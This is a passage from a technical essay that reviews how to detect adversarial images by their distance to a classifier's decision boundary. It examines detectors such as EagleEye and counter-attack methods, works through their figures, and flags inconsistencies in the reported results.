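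The softmax is probably the cause. As in the linear example, the loss gradient almost vanishes when the predicted class has a large lead, so an attack that accepts any other class barely moves at the start if its steps scale with the gradient. An attack towards a chosen class raises a probability that is close to zero, where the gradient keeps its full length. Yu and colleagues attribute the long searches to this saturation. They also used a step size of 0.2 for attacks that accept any class and 0.005 for attacks towards a chosen one, which makes the times even harder to compare.

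### What explains the disagreement?

| Study | Network and data | Attack | Measurement | Genuine | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 80.3% accurate, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | CLEVER, any other class | 0.385 | 0.0005 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same | FGSM | CLEVER, any other class | 0.385 | 0.274 |
| Roth and colleagues | 93.8% accurate, CIFAR-10 | PGD, budget 8/255 | DeepFool with binary search, nearest class | 0.27 | 0.37 |
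| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-101, ImageNet | Attack optimised to withstand noise | Steps to a random class | Few | More |

**The attack** seems to matter most. Zhao and colleagues kept the images, the network and the measurement the same, and FGSM inputs still scored about 550 times as high as Carlini-Wagner inputs. BIM works within a fixed budget, as FGSM does, but its inputs scored only 0.033. So besides knowing that an attack has a fixed budget, one has to know whether it stops at its first success and how the budget compares with the radii of the images.

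Measuring the distance to the least likely class cuts the ratio for Carlini-Wagner inputs on CIFAR-10 from 770 to 4.7. This makes sense because the attacked input is right next to one boundary, usually the one with its original class, and there is no reason to expect it to be near the others. The choice of class probably explains much of what Yu and colleagues saw with their random targets. It can't explain Roth and colleagues' result, because they measured the distance to the nearest boundary.

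CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to the boundary and DeepFool gives an upper bound, so 0.385 and 0.27 can't be compared directly. Within a study, though, measurement error could reverse which inputs appear closer to the boundary only if it affected genuine and adversarial inputs differently.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a common shortcut for estimating distance to the boundary, which divides the predicted class's lead over another class by the local slope of that lead. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. This shortcut would make genuine images look much closer than they are while affecting minimum-norm inputs far less. Following the gradient until the class changed worked better, giving on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point they had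 found. Roth and colleagues also located points where the class changed, so I am fairly confident in their finding about which inputs are closer.

The distance to the boundary also depends on the direction of the search. On MNIST and on DREBIN, a set of Android apps for malware detection, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the boundary was closest in adversarial directions, farther away in directions towards other classes, and farthest in random directions.

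Zhao and colleagues suspect that their CIFAR-10 network was too weak, since genuine images are easy to attack when the classifier is poor. This may partly explain the FGSM result, but Roth and colleagues found no advantage for genuine images on a network with 93.8% accuracy.

A cleaner test would apply both measurements to minimum-norm and fixed-budget inputs made from the same images on the same network. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Roth and colleagues did this.

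### Why high-dimensional data lie near a boundary

There is also a theoretical reason to expect genuine images to be close to a boundary. Yu and colleagues cite two 2018 papers, one by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi and one by Shafahi and colleagues, which argue that small adversarial perturbations are hard to avoid in high dimensions.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each image is a random point with 3,072 independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and that a classifier splits these points into two equally likely classes. A flat boundary through the centre keeps the points as far from it as possible, but even then half of them are within 0.67 of the boundary and 99% are within 2.58. A typical point is about 55 from the centre, so nearly every point can change class by moving less than 5% of that distance.

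As the number of coordinates grows, the typical length of a point grows but distances to the boundary don't. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a typical length of 388, but 99% of points are still within 2.58 of the boundary. The argument also applies to a chosen class: if it contains only a thousandth of all points, 99% of points are within 5.4 of it. This fits the observation that genuine ImageNet images can be moved into a random class quickly.

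Real images are not independent random numbers, so none of these figures apply to them directly, but the general picture holds. In the PGD experiment by Roth and colleagues, the perturbation was on average 7.5% as long as the distance to the nearest other image in the data. Images typically crossed into another class 43% of the way along the perturbation, which is about 3% of that distance.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that the boundary is close in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, and the distance grew slowly. In a normally trained network, the changes became visible to a person only beyond about the fiftieth direction. In a network trained against attacks, the boundary was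 farther away and the changes became visible at about the twentieth. The training method affected the distance much more than test accuracy did, which is another reason to doubt that weak accuracy alone explains the FGSM scores.

This is consistent with the CLEVER scores for Carlini-Wagner inputs. The theory concerns how close genuine images are to the boundary relative to the size of an image or the gaps between images, while a detector relies on how close they are relative to adversarial inputs. A genuine image at 0.27 is very close by the theory's standard, but an attacked one at 0.003 is ninety times closer.

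Paiton and colleagues measured only genuine images. The direct comparisons of genuine and adversarial images date from 2019 to 2022 and use convolutional networks, so it is unclear how well their results apply to current vision models.

### How much genuine radii vary

Individual images vary widely around the average. Among those that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured, some were less than 0.01 from the boundary and at least one was 2.14 away, more than 200 times as far. An attack with a 2% overshoot would move that distant image about 0.04 past the boundary, leaving it farther from the boundary than some genuine images are.

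The CLEVER scores support the same conclusion. If Zhao and colleagues' intervals are ordinary confidence intervals for the mean score of 100 images, the scores of genuine CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly three times their mean. Scores can't be negative, so a few images must score far above the mean, and a typical image probably scores well below it.

Some genuine images are close to a boundary for reasons a person can recognise. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird with parallel wires above and below it. In the last hidden layer of a small ResNet, the photograph was 0.37 from the nearest boundary. Editing out the wires raised the distance to 1.23. The training set contained only 5,000 birds, and none of its images looked much like this one.

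Misclassified images are another source of small radii. Flek and colleagues found them easy to flip, and in the examples that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plot, they are much closer to the boundary than correctly classified images. They count as false positives when flagged, but an operator might still want to know about them.

### Why the overlap matters more than the means

A detector that flags small radii makes an error whenever a radius falls on the wrong side of its threshold, so the two means don't directly determine its error rates.

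Suppose half of the genuine images have a radius of 0.0004 and the other half 0.77, so their mean is 0.385. If all adversarial inputs have a radius of 0.0005, the means differ by a factor of 770, as in the CLEVER experiment, but any threshold that catches the attacks also flags half of the genuine images. Suppose instead that genuine radii all lie between 0.9 and 1.0 and adversarial ones between 0.7 and 0.8. The means then differ by only about a quarter, but a threshold of 0.85 separates the two groups without error.

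For a more realistic case, assume that the logarithms of the genuine radii follow a normal distribution, and that an attack with a 2% overshoot leaves every input at a fiftieth of its original distance. The ratio between the two means is then always 50. What changes is how widely the radii vary from image to image:

| One standard deviation multiplies the radius by | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
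|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 27% |

Overlap also affects real detectors. When Zhao and colleagues counted the steps needed to attack each input, AUROC on the weak CIFAR-10 network was at least 0.98 for Carlini-Wagner inputs but only 0.65 to 0.71 for FGSM inputs. Yu and colleagues attribute their false positive rate, which they call relatively high, to the large variance of their measurements.

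Measuring distance outside pixel space may reduce the overlap. Yousefzadeh considers pixel distance a poor test because genuine images are often so close to a boundary. In the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of his network, though, the adversarial versions of the test images were closer to a boundary than every genuine image, including the ambiguous ones. One image's distance to the boundary fell from 2.49 to 0.0001 after an attack.

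That separation is less surprising than it looks, because the class scores are linear functions of this layer. The distance to the boundary with a given class is therefore proportional to the predicted class's lead in score over that class. Any attack that stops when the two scores are nearly tied will produce an input close to the boundary in this layer, however far it had to move the pixels. An attacker who requires a confidence margin increases that distance, and can make it as large as that of an ordinary genuine image if the perturbation budget allows.

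## How does EagleEye estimate the distance without knowing the attack?

EagleEye, the detector that Ji and colleagues published in 2018, measures how many random changes it takes to alter an input's class. Ji and colleagues didn't use the adversarial radius directly because attacks measure distance in different norms, and a radius in one norm is at best useful against attacks that use that norm. The best threshold also varies with the data and the network, so EagleEye makes the same measurement on altered copies of the input and compares the results, instead of using one threshold for all images.

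It runs beside an existing classifier and requires no retraining. It does need access to the classifier's gradients, which a defender normally has.

### Choosing where to change the image

EagleEye changes only the parts of an image that most affect its classification, because randomly changing the whole image is an inefficient way to find a nearby boundary.

EagleEye ranks all pixel values by their influence on the output, measured for instance by the gradient, and gives the k-th value a weight of c^(−k). With the default c = 1.25, the top value has weight 0.8, the second 0.64 and the tenth 0.11. EagleEye then adds up the weights in every 4 × 4 square of the image (a 32 × 32 image has 841 of them) and picks the square with the highest total. It removes the weights in that square and repeats until it has eight squares. Without the removal, the squares would cluster around the top pixel, because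 each pixel that isn't near the edge belongs to 16 squares.

The constant c controls how strongly the choice favors the most influential pixels. At c = 1.25, the ten most influential values hold 89% of the total weight, but at c = 1.01 they hold only about 9%. Ji and colleagues want to spread the choice out somewhat because the influential pixels shift when the image changes, usually to somewhere nearby, and EagleEye has to test changed copies as well. The eight squares cover at most 128 pixels, an eighth of a 32 × 32 image.

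### The probe

Within these squares, EagleEye picks values at random and sets each one to its maximum or minimum. The sampling rate is the share of values it picks, so at a rate of 5% it changes about six of 128 values. EagleEye looks for the lowest rate that changes the predicted class, and Ji and colleagues call this rate the input's probe, ρ. An input close to a boundary should need few changes and so have a low probe.

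The probe is only loosely related to the adversarial radius, because it is a share of pixels instead of a distance and random changes are far less efficient than those of an attack. It also depends on how many random changes EagleEye tries at each rate. If one random change in a hundred alters the class at a given rate, ten tries find one about 10% of the time and 200 tries about 87% of the time, so more tries give a lower probe. Ji and colleagues don't state how many tries they make at each rate. This matters less because EagleEye only compares probes with each other, and using the same number of tries throughout shifts all of them in the same direction.

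### Shadow inputs and the score

EagleEye next makes more random changes to the received input at rate ρ and keeps the altered copies that the classifier assigns to another class. Ji and colleagues call these copies shadow inputs and use four by default. Since ρ was the lowest rate that changed the class, the shadow inputs should be just across the boundary. EagleEye then measures the probe ρ' of each shadow input in the same way.

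If the received input is genuine, it should be well inside its region while its shadow inputs are close to the boundary, which makes ρ much larger than ρ'. If it is adversarial, it is just across a boundary itself, and the two probes should be similar. For each shadow input, EagleEye computes

1 / (1 + exp(1 − ρ/ρ'))

and averages the results. If the average is below 0.625, it treats the input as suspicious.

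- With equal probes, the exponent is 0 and the score is 1/2.
- With ρ = 0.20 and ρ' = 0.05, the ratio is 4 and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 0.95.
- A score of exactly 0.625 requires a ratio of 1 + ln(0.625/0.375), about 1.51.

So when all four shadow inputs have the same probe, an input passes if its own probe is at least about 1.5 times theirs.

Ji and colleagues suggest reading the score roughly as the probability that the input is genuine, though it isn't calibrated for that, since even a ratio of zero gives 0.27. The formula helps because no single shadow input can add more than 1 to the sum. Suppose three shadow inputs have the same probe as the received input, and the fourth has a tiny probe by chance. The average is then below (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625, however large the fourth ratio is, so EagleEye still flags the input. If it averaged the ratios themselves, a fourth ratio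 of 10 would raise the mean to 3.25 and the input would pass.

The expected gap between the two cases is based on an experiment with actual attacks. Ji and colleagues perturbed genuine images using two attacks that change a few pixels at a time, then attacked the results to return them to their original class. In over 80% of cases, the second perturbation was at most a fifth as long as the first. If probes followed the same pattern, most genuine inputs would have a ratio of at least 5 and a score of at least 0.98. Random probing is much less precise than an attack, which is presumably why the threshold must be so much lower.

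### Why an input's neighbours can replace a global threshold

A distance threshold can flag a fragile genuine image before an attacked one, as in the linear example. The invented figures below show how the ratio can help and two cases where it can't.

| Input | ρ | ρ' | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, robust | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Genuine, fragile | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.88 |
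| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Genuine, almost on the boundary | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, far past the boundary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.95 |

Any threshold on ρ that catches the first adversarial input also flags the fragile genuine one, because 0.06 is lower than 0.10. The ratio puts them in the right order. It also cancels differences in scale. If one network needs twice as many changed pixels as another for every input, both probes double and the ratio stays the same. This is the main reason to expect one set of settings to work on several datasets.

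The comparison doesn't help with a genuine image that is already about as close to the boundary as its own shadow inputs. It also fails for an attack that continues well past the boundary, because the attacked input is then inside its new region just as a genuine input would be. EagleEye doesn't need a common unit of distance, but it still relies on the attacker stopping soon after crossing the boundary.

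### Guessing the original class

For a suspicious input, EagleEye also estimates the class it had before the attack. An attacked input tends to return to its original class, so EagleEye outputs the most common class among the shadow inputs. This takes no extra computation because EagleEye already has the shadow inputs.

By construction, every shadow input has a different class from the received input, so the vote always contradicts the classifier. When EagleEye wrongly flags a genuine image that the classifier got right, the vote's guess is always wrong. Ji and colleagues give a human operator both the guess and the classifier's output, rather than replacing the output automatically.

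### The lower bound on the radius

EagleEye depends on genuine inputs being reasonably far from the boundary. In support of this, Ji and colleagues cite the bound mentioned earlier:

ρ(x) ≥ φ(x) / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖)

Here ρ(x) is the true adversarial radius rather than the probe, and φ(x) is √2 times the gap between the two highest class probabilities. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖ of a layer's weight matrix is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

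EagleEye adapts this bound from Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, studies why networks perform well on new data and gives four lower bounds on the radius, of which the Frobenius version is the loosest. A tighter one uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. The Frobenius norm can be much larger because it is computed as if all the rows of the matrix could stretch the same vector at once.

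Sokolić and colleagues illustrate the difference with M × M matrices whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix doesn't lengthen any vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √M. Over L layers, the spectral norms multiply to 1 and the Frobenius norms to M^(L/2). With seven layers and M = 256, the Frobenius product is about 268 million. For a completely confident prediction, the spectral bound guarantees a radius of 1.41 and the Frobenius bound 0.000000005. Each extra layer makes the Frobenius bound 16 times weaker.

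The tightest of the four bounds uses the steepest slope of the network near the input. Nobody can compute it directly, because "near" means within the radius one is trying to find, but CLEVER estimates something similar by sampling.

The bound has two further weaknesses as an argument for detection. It applies to every input, so a confident adversarial input has the same guarantee as an equally confident genuine one. It also doesn't support Ji and colleagues' conclusion that making a network more confident should make attacks easier to detect. Their example is defensive distillation, which makes a network more confident by training it on the class probabilities of another network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation raises confidence largely by inflating the scores that go into the softmax, whose average total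 size rose from 5.8 to 482. Scaling up all scores by the same factor raises confidence without moving any decision boundary. It also raises the norm of the last layer, which weakens the bound.

EagleEye's algorithm doesn't use the bound, so these weaknesses don't affect its results. But they mean the case for EagleEye is almost entirely empirical.

### The tests

Ji and colleagues tested EagleEye on three datasets with one network each: a plain convolutional network for MNIST, a maxout network for CIFAR-10, and a network-in-network model for SVHN, a set of 32 × 32 photographs of house numbers. The last two are designs from 2013 and 2014. They used the same settings throughout and faced the detector with four targeted attacks, each aiming at a randomly chosen wrong class:

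- FGSM, with every pixel moving by at most 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ji and colleagues describe it as a search for the smallest step that works.
- A one-step attack by Huang and colleagues from 2015, under the same limit. It approximates the class probabilities as linear in the input and moves each pixel in the direction that most favours the target class over the original one.
- JSMA, one of the two-entry attacks discussed earlier, with a limit of 112 changed pixels.
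- A variant of JSMA that Carlini and Wagner published in July 2016 to defeat defensive distillation. It scales the inflated scores back down before computing gradients. On distilled MNIST networks it reached the target class for 96.4% of images, where the original JSMA had managed 0.45%.

The last of these differs from the Carlini-Wagner attack that later detection papers use, which came out a month later, when Carlini and Wagner introduced three new attacks for three different norms. The experiment includes neither that attack nor PGD. All four attacks it does include stop at or soon after their first success, so it tests only attacks that meet EagleEye's assumption.

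The table gives the range over the four attacks. The last column is calculated from the other figures, since Ji and colleagues don't report false positive rates.

| Data | Network's accuracy | Recall | Precision | Inferred false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.2–100% | 95.0–98.4% | 2–5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 94.4–99.6% | 88.8–91.2% | 10–12% |
| SVHN | 95.2% | 96.4–99.2% | 87.3–88.6% | 12–14% |

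Recall is high everywhere, including against attacks that work quite differently from the probe. It averages 98.8% against JSMA and its variant, which set pixels to their extremes just as EagleEye does, and 97.9% against the two attacks that shift every pixel slightly. This small difference is good evidence that the probe isn't tied to one norm.

The evidence is weaker that EagleEye is attack-agnostic in the sense that it was tuned without the attacks it faces. Ji and colleagues report that the threshold of 0.625 works well across all the known attacks, which suggests that they looked at those attacks before choosing it. One number can't be fitted very closely to twelve combinations of attack and dataset, so choosing it this way probably had only a modest effect on recall.

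Ji and colleagues give two figures for how often EagleEye recovered the original class: the 66.0% mentioned earlier, for JSMA on CIFAR-10, and 85.6% for Huang's attack on MNIST. Both are shares of the attacks that EagleEye had detected. Since it detected 96.4% of the JSMA inputs on CIFAR-10, it recovered the class of about 64% of all of them. They offer these figures as examples and don't report the other ten combinations, so we can't calculate an average.

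When combined with defensive distillation, EagleEye also flagged every input that the 2016 Carlini-Wagner variant had made against a distilled network, on all three datasets. The detailed results cover only adversarial inputs, though, and a detector that flags everything would do equally well on those. A separate test covered attackers who know about EagleEye and no longer try to keep their perturbations minimal.

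### How many genuine inputs does EagleEye flag?

Ji and colleagues describe their pools of genuine and adversarial inputs as nearly balanced, so we can estimate the false positive rate from recall and precision. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, recall is 98.4% and precision is 88.8%. If each pool holds N inputs, EagleEye catches 0.984N attacks. These make up 88.8% of the inputs it flags, so it flags 0.984N/0.888 = 1.108N in total. The other 0.124N flagged inputs are genuine, which gives a false positive rate of about 12%.

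The result changes little if the pools differ slightly in size. FGSM succeeded on 96.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and an adversarial pool smaller by that factor lowers the estimate from 12.4% to 12.0%. Assuming equal pools is riskier on MNIST, where FGSM succeeded on only 15.3% of images and Huang's attack on 22.4%. Those pools could be equal only if the evaluation left out most of the genuine images. Otherwise, the 5% in the table for FGSM would be less than 1%.

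The samples also seem to be smaller than the experiment's description suggests. Ji and colleagues drew 5,000 genuine inputs per dataset and attacked all of them. But all twelve recall figures are multiples of 0.4%, as they would be if each were a count out of 250. With 250 adversarial inputs, the precision figures also correspond to whole numbers of false positives, such as 31 in the FGSM example. If the genuine pool was 250 too, the 95% interval around the 12.4% false positive rate runs from about 8% to 17%.

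This would also explain why the inferred false positive rate on CIFAR-10 varies between attacks. EagleEye handles genuine inputs the same way whichever attack it is tested against, so the true rate can't depend on the attack. Averaging over the four attacks gives better estimates of about 3% on MNIST, 11% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on SVHN.

For most uses, 11% is too high. On a service where one image in a thousand is adversarial, precision would fall from nearly 90% to below 1%.

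Automatic correction would also introduce errors at these rates. In the JSMA test on CIFAR-10, EagleEye would correct about 64% of the attacked images but misclassify about 11% of the genuine ones that the network had classified correctly. Replacing the network's output would therefore reduce total errors only if more than about one image in seven were adversarial, ignoring genuine images that the network had already misclassified.

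It isn't clear which genuine images EagleEye flags. Ji and colleagues suspect those with low classification confidence, which would fit the bound and the ease with which Flek and colleagues flipped misclassified images. Their own figures don't fit this well. Misclassified images should on average have lower confidence than the rest, so one would expect EagleEye to flag them more often. It flagged 5.6% of them on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on SVHN, which is about half the inferred rate for genuine images in general on CIFAR-10 and about a third of it on SVHN. There may have been few misclassified images (a pool of 5,000 MNIST digits would contain only about 25), but that doesn't obviously account for the result on CIFAR-10, where the network gets one image in seven wrong. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the false positives either, since their rate was at least as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, although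 the network was much more accurate on SVHN.

Ji and colleagues reported precision without a false positive rate, which was already against the advice of the time. In 2017, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and recommended reporting both true and false positive rates and testing on more than MNIST. EagleEye was tested on more than MNIST. More recent work tends to fix the false positive rate first. For example, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-10 at false positive rates of 5% and 50%, using a 110-layer ResNet. EagleEye's recall on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate is unknown. It must be lower than the 94–99.6% that Ji and colleagues measured at about 11%, because a threshold that gives fewer false positives also catches fewer adversarial inputs, but how much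 lower depends on scores that they did not publish.

Ji and colleagues also give no running times, though they list light-weight execution among their goals. EagleEye has to measure five probes per image, one for the input and four for its shadow inputs. If each probe used 20 sampling rates with 50 tries at each rate, a single image would require 5,000 runs of the classifier.

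## How does attacking an input a second time reveal the first attack?

EagleEye finds a nearby boundary by changing pixels at random, which takes many tries. An attack algorithm finds one much faster, and a defender can run the same algorithms as an attacker. In a counter-attack, the defender attacks every received input and records how large a perturbation, or how many steps, it takes to change the class. A small perturbation or a low step count suggests that somebody has already attacked the input. In the linear example, a counter-attack has to move the genuine point by 4 but the attacked one by only 0.08.

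### The first experiments

Worzyk and Kramer (2018), in *Properties of adv−1*, made 1,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks, then attacked those images again and called the results adv⁻¹. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and the virtual adversarial method, which looks for the direction in which the class probabilities change most. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images, but did not run JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much computation.

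On MNIST, the second perturbation had a smaller mean L2 length than the first when the second attack was Carlini-Wagner, FGSM or JSMA. This was true after every first attack except BIM, and the 99% confidence intervals of the means did not overlap. The other two datasets gave similar results. Worzyk and Kramer concluded that a threshold on the length should be able to separate genuine from adversarial images. They did not test one, and means alone don't show how much the two groups overlap.

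Attacking twice with Carlini-Wagner also returned 99.6% of the MNIST images, 97.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 96.6% of the ImageNet images to their original class. With JSMA as the second attack on MNIST, only about 11% returned, as one would expect if JSMA's target were chosen at random from the nine other classes.

BIM inputs rarely returned, whichever attack was used second. On average, 15.5% did on MNIST and 0.26% on CIFAR-10. Worzyk and Kramer had adapted FGSM to use the smallest ε that worked but left BIM at the software's standard settings, so BIM probably moved images far past the boundary.

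*Detection by Attack* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reinvented the method as the "undercover attack". They add adversarial inputs to the classifier's training data, then train a small neural network as the detector. It measures how much the counter-attack changes the class probabilities, not the pixels. Because this detector learns from adversarial inputs, it is attack-agnostic only towards attacks that were not in its training data. *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, 2020) extended adv⁻¹ to voice commands and reported 99.9% accuracy in certain cases.

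In all of these early experiments, the Carlini-Wagner attack was the easiest for a counter-attack to detect, even though it was among the hardest for other detectors.

### The proof for Carlini-Wagner attacks

Rottmann and colleagues explain this result with a proof for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. Write x₀ for the genuine image and xₖ for the attacked image after k iterations. The attack lowers

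F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + a·f(x)

where f(x) is the original class's lead in score over the strongest other class, or zero once another class leads. The constant a sets the weight of this penalty.

The proof first shows that the attack converges to a stationary point x*, where no small move lowers F to first order. It assumes that the attack's steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. It also assumes a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into finitely many convex polytopes, and its scores are linear inside each one.

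If the attack succeeds, x* must be on the decision boundary. Inside the new class's region, only the distance term of F remains. A small move towards x₀ therefore always lowers F, so no point there can be stationary.

The linear example shows why a has to be large enough. The genuine point is 4 from the boundary and the lead falls by 5 per unit of distance, so after a move of length s towards the boundary, F is s² + 5a(4 − s). With a = 1, F is lowest at s = 2.5, so the attack stops before it reaches the boundary. With any a above 1.6, F falls until the boundary and rises beyond it, so the attack stops at the boundary, where s = 4.

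The counter-attack starts from xₖ and lowers a function of the same form,

‖x − xₖ‖² + b·f₂(x)

where f₂ is the lead of the wrong class. Suppose that xₖ is within ε of x*. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the counter-attack then never moves more than 3ε away from x*.

To see why, suppose it has reached a point x between 2ε and 3ε from x*. Both terms then push it back towards x*. The first pulls x towards xₖ, which is within ε of x*. The second lowers the wrong class's lead, which is positive at x and zero at x*. Because x and x* belong to the same polytope, the lead falls linearly from x to x*, so a step that lowers it also has a component towards x*. If the steps are small enough not to overshoot, each one brings x closer to x*, so x never gets farther than 3ε away.

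How small the steps must be depends on how much the slope of the lead varies near x*. If C is its steepest slope there and c its gentlest, Rottmann and colleagues require a step size below

1 / (16(1 + C/c)²)

When C is three times c, this equals 1/256. The rough estimate in the proof supports only a third of this value, but a sharper estimate of the first term's pull justifies the full value.

The counter-attack therefore ends at most 3ε + ε = 4ε from where it started. Since ε only has to exceed the distance between xₖ and x*, we can choose it to be less than twice that distance. The counter-attack's perturbation is then at most eight times that distance. As the first attack runs longer, xₖ approaches x*, so the counter-attack's perturbation shrinks to zero.

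Almost no genuine images are exactly on the boundary, so one can choose a threshold so small that only a tiny share of them falls below it. Once the first attack has run long enough, almost all attacked images are below the same threshold. This is true however small the threshold is, so AUROC tends to 1.

The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The attack is the L2 version without a confidence margin, and it succeeds.
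- At x*, every pixel value is strictly between 0 and 1. This may fail for handwritten digits, where most pixels of the genuine image are exactly 0.
- The stationary points are isolated from each other. Rottmann and colleagues prove this for a large a, provided that the gradients of the polytopes that meet at x* are linearly independent.
- The first attack has run long enough that the ball of radius 3ε around x* contains only polytopes that touch x*.
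- The lead has a non-zero slope in every polytope, and no border between polytopes coincides with the decision boundary. Rottmann and colleagues expect both to be true of almost any network trained in the ordinary way.
- The counter-attack uses a large enough b and small enough steps, and stops as soon as the class changes.
- Genuine images have a continuous distribution and the decision boundary has no volume, so that the chance of a genuine image lying exactly on it is zero.

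### Why the limit is not a guarantee for a detector

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Suppose 1% of genuine images are within 0.001 of the boundary. Because of the factor of eight, an attacked image must be within 0.000125 of x* before the proof guarantees that it falls below that threshold. Getting that close could take a hundred iterations or a million, and the attacker chooses how many to run. Stopping early leaves the attacker with a slightly longer perturbation.

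A defender also can't set up the counter-attack exactly as the proof requires. The smallest b in the proof is 8ε/c, and ε depends on the distance to x*, which the defender doesn't know. In practice, the defender has to search for a suitable b.

Even if the AUROC were perfect in the limit, a defender would still have to choose a threshold without knowing how long the attacker ran the attack. The longer an attack runs, the closer the attacked images get to the boundary, so a lower threshold would catch them with fewer false positives. Rottmann and colleagues left attacks with a confidence margin to future work, though they expected the counter-attack to remain partly effective against them.

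### Two moons

Rottmann and colleagues first tested the theorem on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. They trained a network with one hidden layer of eight units on 2,000 points, and it correctly classified 93.3% of 300 test points. In two dimensions they could find x* by checking a fine grid, which is impossible for images. They attacked half of the test points and used the other half as genuine inputs.

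Every counter-attack ended within 3ε of x*, even when the ball of radius 3ε contained polytopes that don't touch x*. The attacked points were still approaching x* after 2,048 iterations, but AUROC had already reached 1. The share of points that returned to their original class approached 100%.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works as described, although the test was favourable because Rottmann and colleagues set ε separately for each point from its known x*. They couldn't do this on CIFAR-10 or check the theorem's assumptions there, but AUROC and the return rate still rose with the number of iterations in much the same way. After 1,024 iterations, five images failed to return to their original class. Three kept the wrong class and two moved to another one.

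### Photographs and mismatched norms

The proof covers only L2, so the next experiment paired first attacks and counter-attacks in three norms. Rottmann and colleagues ran each for 1,000 iterations at default settings, on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a pre-trained Inception network for ImageNet. They again took genuine and attacked images from separate halves of the test set. They used 5,000 images of each kind for most CIFAR-10 pairs and 500 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

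| Data | Counter-attack | First attack L0 | First attack L2 | First attack L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 91.86 | 99.62 | 99.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 91.25 | 99.13 | 99.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 89.23 | 96.81 | 96.29 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 98.73 | 99.30 | 99.73 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 95.82 | 96.04 | 96.75 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 96.31 | 94.55 | 95.61 |

Guessing the attack's norm wrongly makes detection only very slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, every counter-attack separates L0 attacks less well than the other two types. This is consistent with the geometry, since an L0 attack need not end close to the decision boundary.

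As labelled, the table also makes L0 the best counter-attack in every column. But Rottmann and colleagues write that L0 does worse and L2 does best, and they treat the columns as the counter-attacks. Either the labels or the text must have the first attack and the counter-attack swapped. The results for pairs of attacks that use the same norm are the same either way. L2 needed the least computation.

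The numbers of errors give a less flattering picture than AUROC. On CIFAR-10, with matching norms and a threshold that favours recall, the results were:

| Norm | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 94.5% | 15.2% |
| L2 | 96.3% | 4.2% |
| L-infinity | 98.4% | 16.3% |

For L2, that means 208 false positives and 183 missed attacks among 10,000 images. The paper's text gives 16 and 56, but only the larger numbers match its reported accuracy of 96.1%. Rottmann and colleagues list 97.9% for the undercover attack on the same kind of input, so the trained detector may be slightly better against this attack.

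Almost all images returned to their original class after the second attack, in every norm. For L0 the rate was 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet, and for L-infinity it was 99.5% and 97.6%. A targeted first attack on CIFAR-10 lowered the L2 return rate from 99.9% to 73.3%, but detection was no harder because the targeted attack also ends at a boundary.

### Counting steps instead of measuring distance

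Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack takes 1,000 iterations per image, and the search for b multiplies that number. Zhao and colleagues' detector, *Attack as Defense*, needs far less computation because it stops at the first success and counts the iterations needed to get there. They also considered measuring running time, but that varies with the computer's other work.

Not every attack is suitable as a counter-attack. Zhao and colleagues tried eight on genuine and adversarial MNIST digits. FGSM takes one step on any input, so it needs the same amount of computation for both. Carlini-Wagner's internal search made its running time erratic, and an attack based on local search failed too often. They settled on four counter-attacks: BIM in L-infinity, BIM in L2, JSMA, and a decision-based attack that uses only the predicted class. They kept the same settings for all datasets and networks,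 so it matters little that they chose the counter-attacks after seeing some adversarial inputs.

The detector runs one or more of these on the received input and then classifies the counts in one of two ways.

The nearest-neighbour version stores the counts of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 adversarial inputs. It flags a new input if most of the 100 stored inputs with the most similar counts are adversarial. It needs examples of attacks, and Zhao and colleagues mostly trained and tested it on the same attack.

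The other version needs only genuine inputs, so it is attack-agnostic apart from the choice of counter-attacks. It computes a standard score

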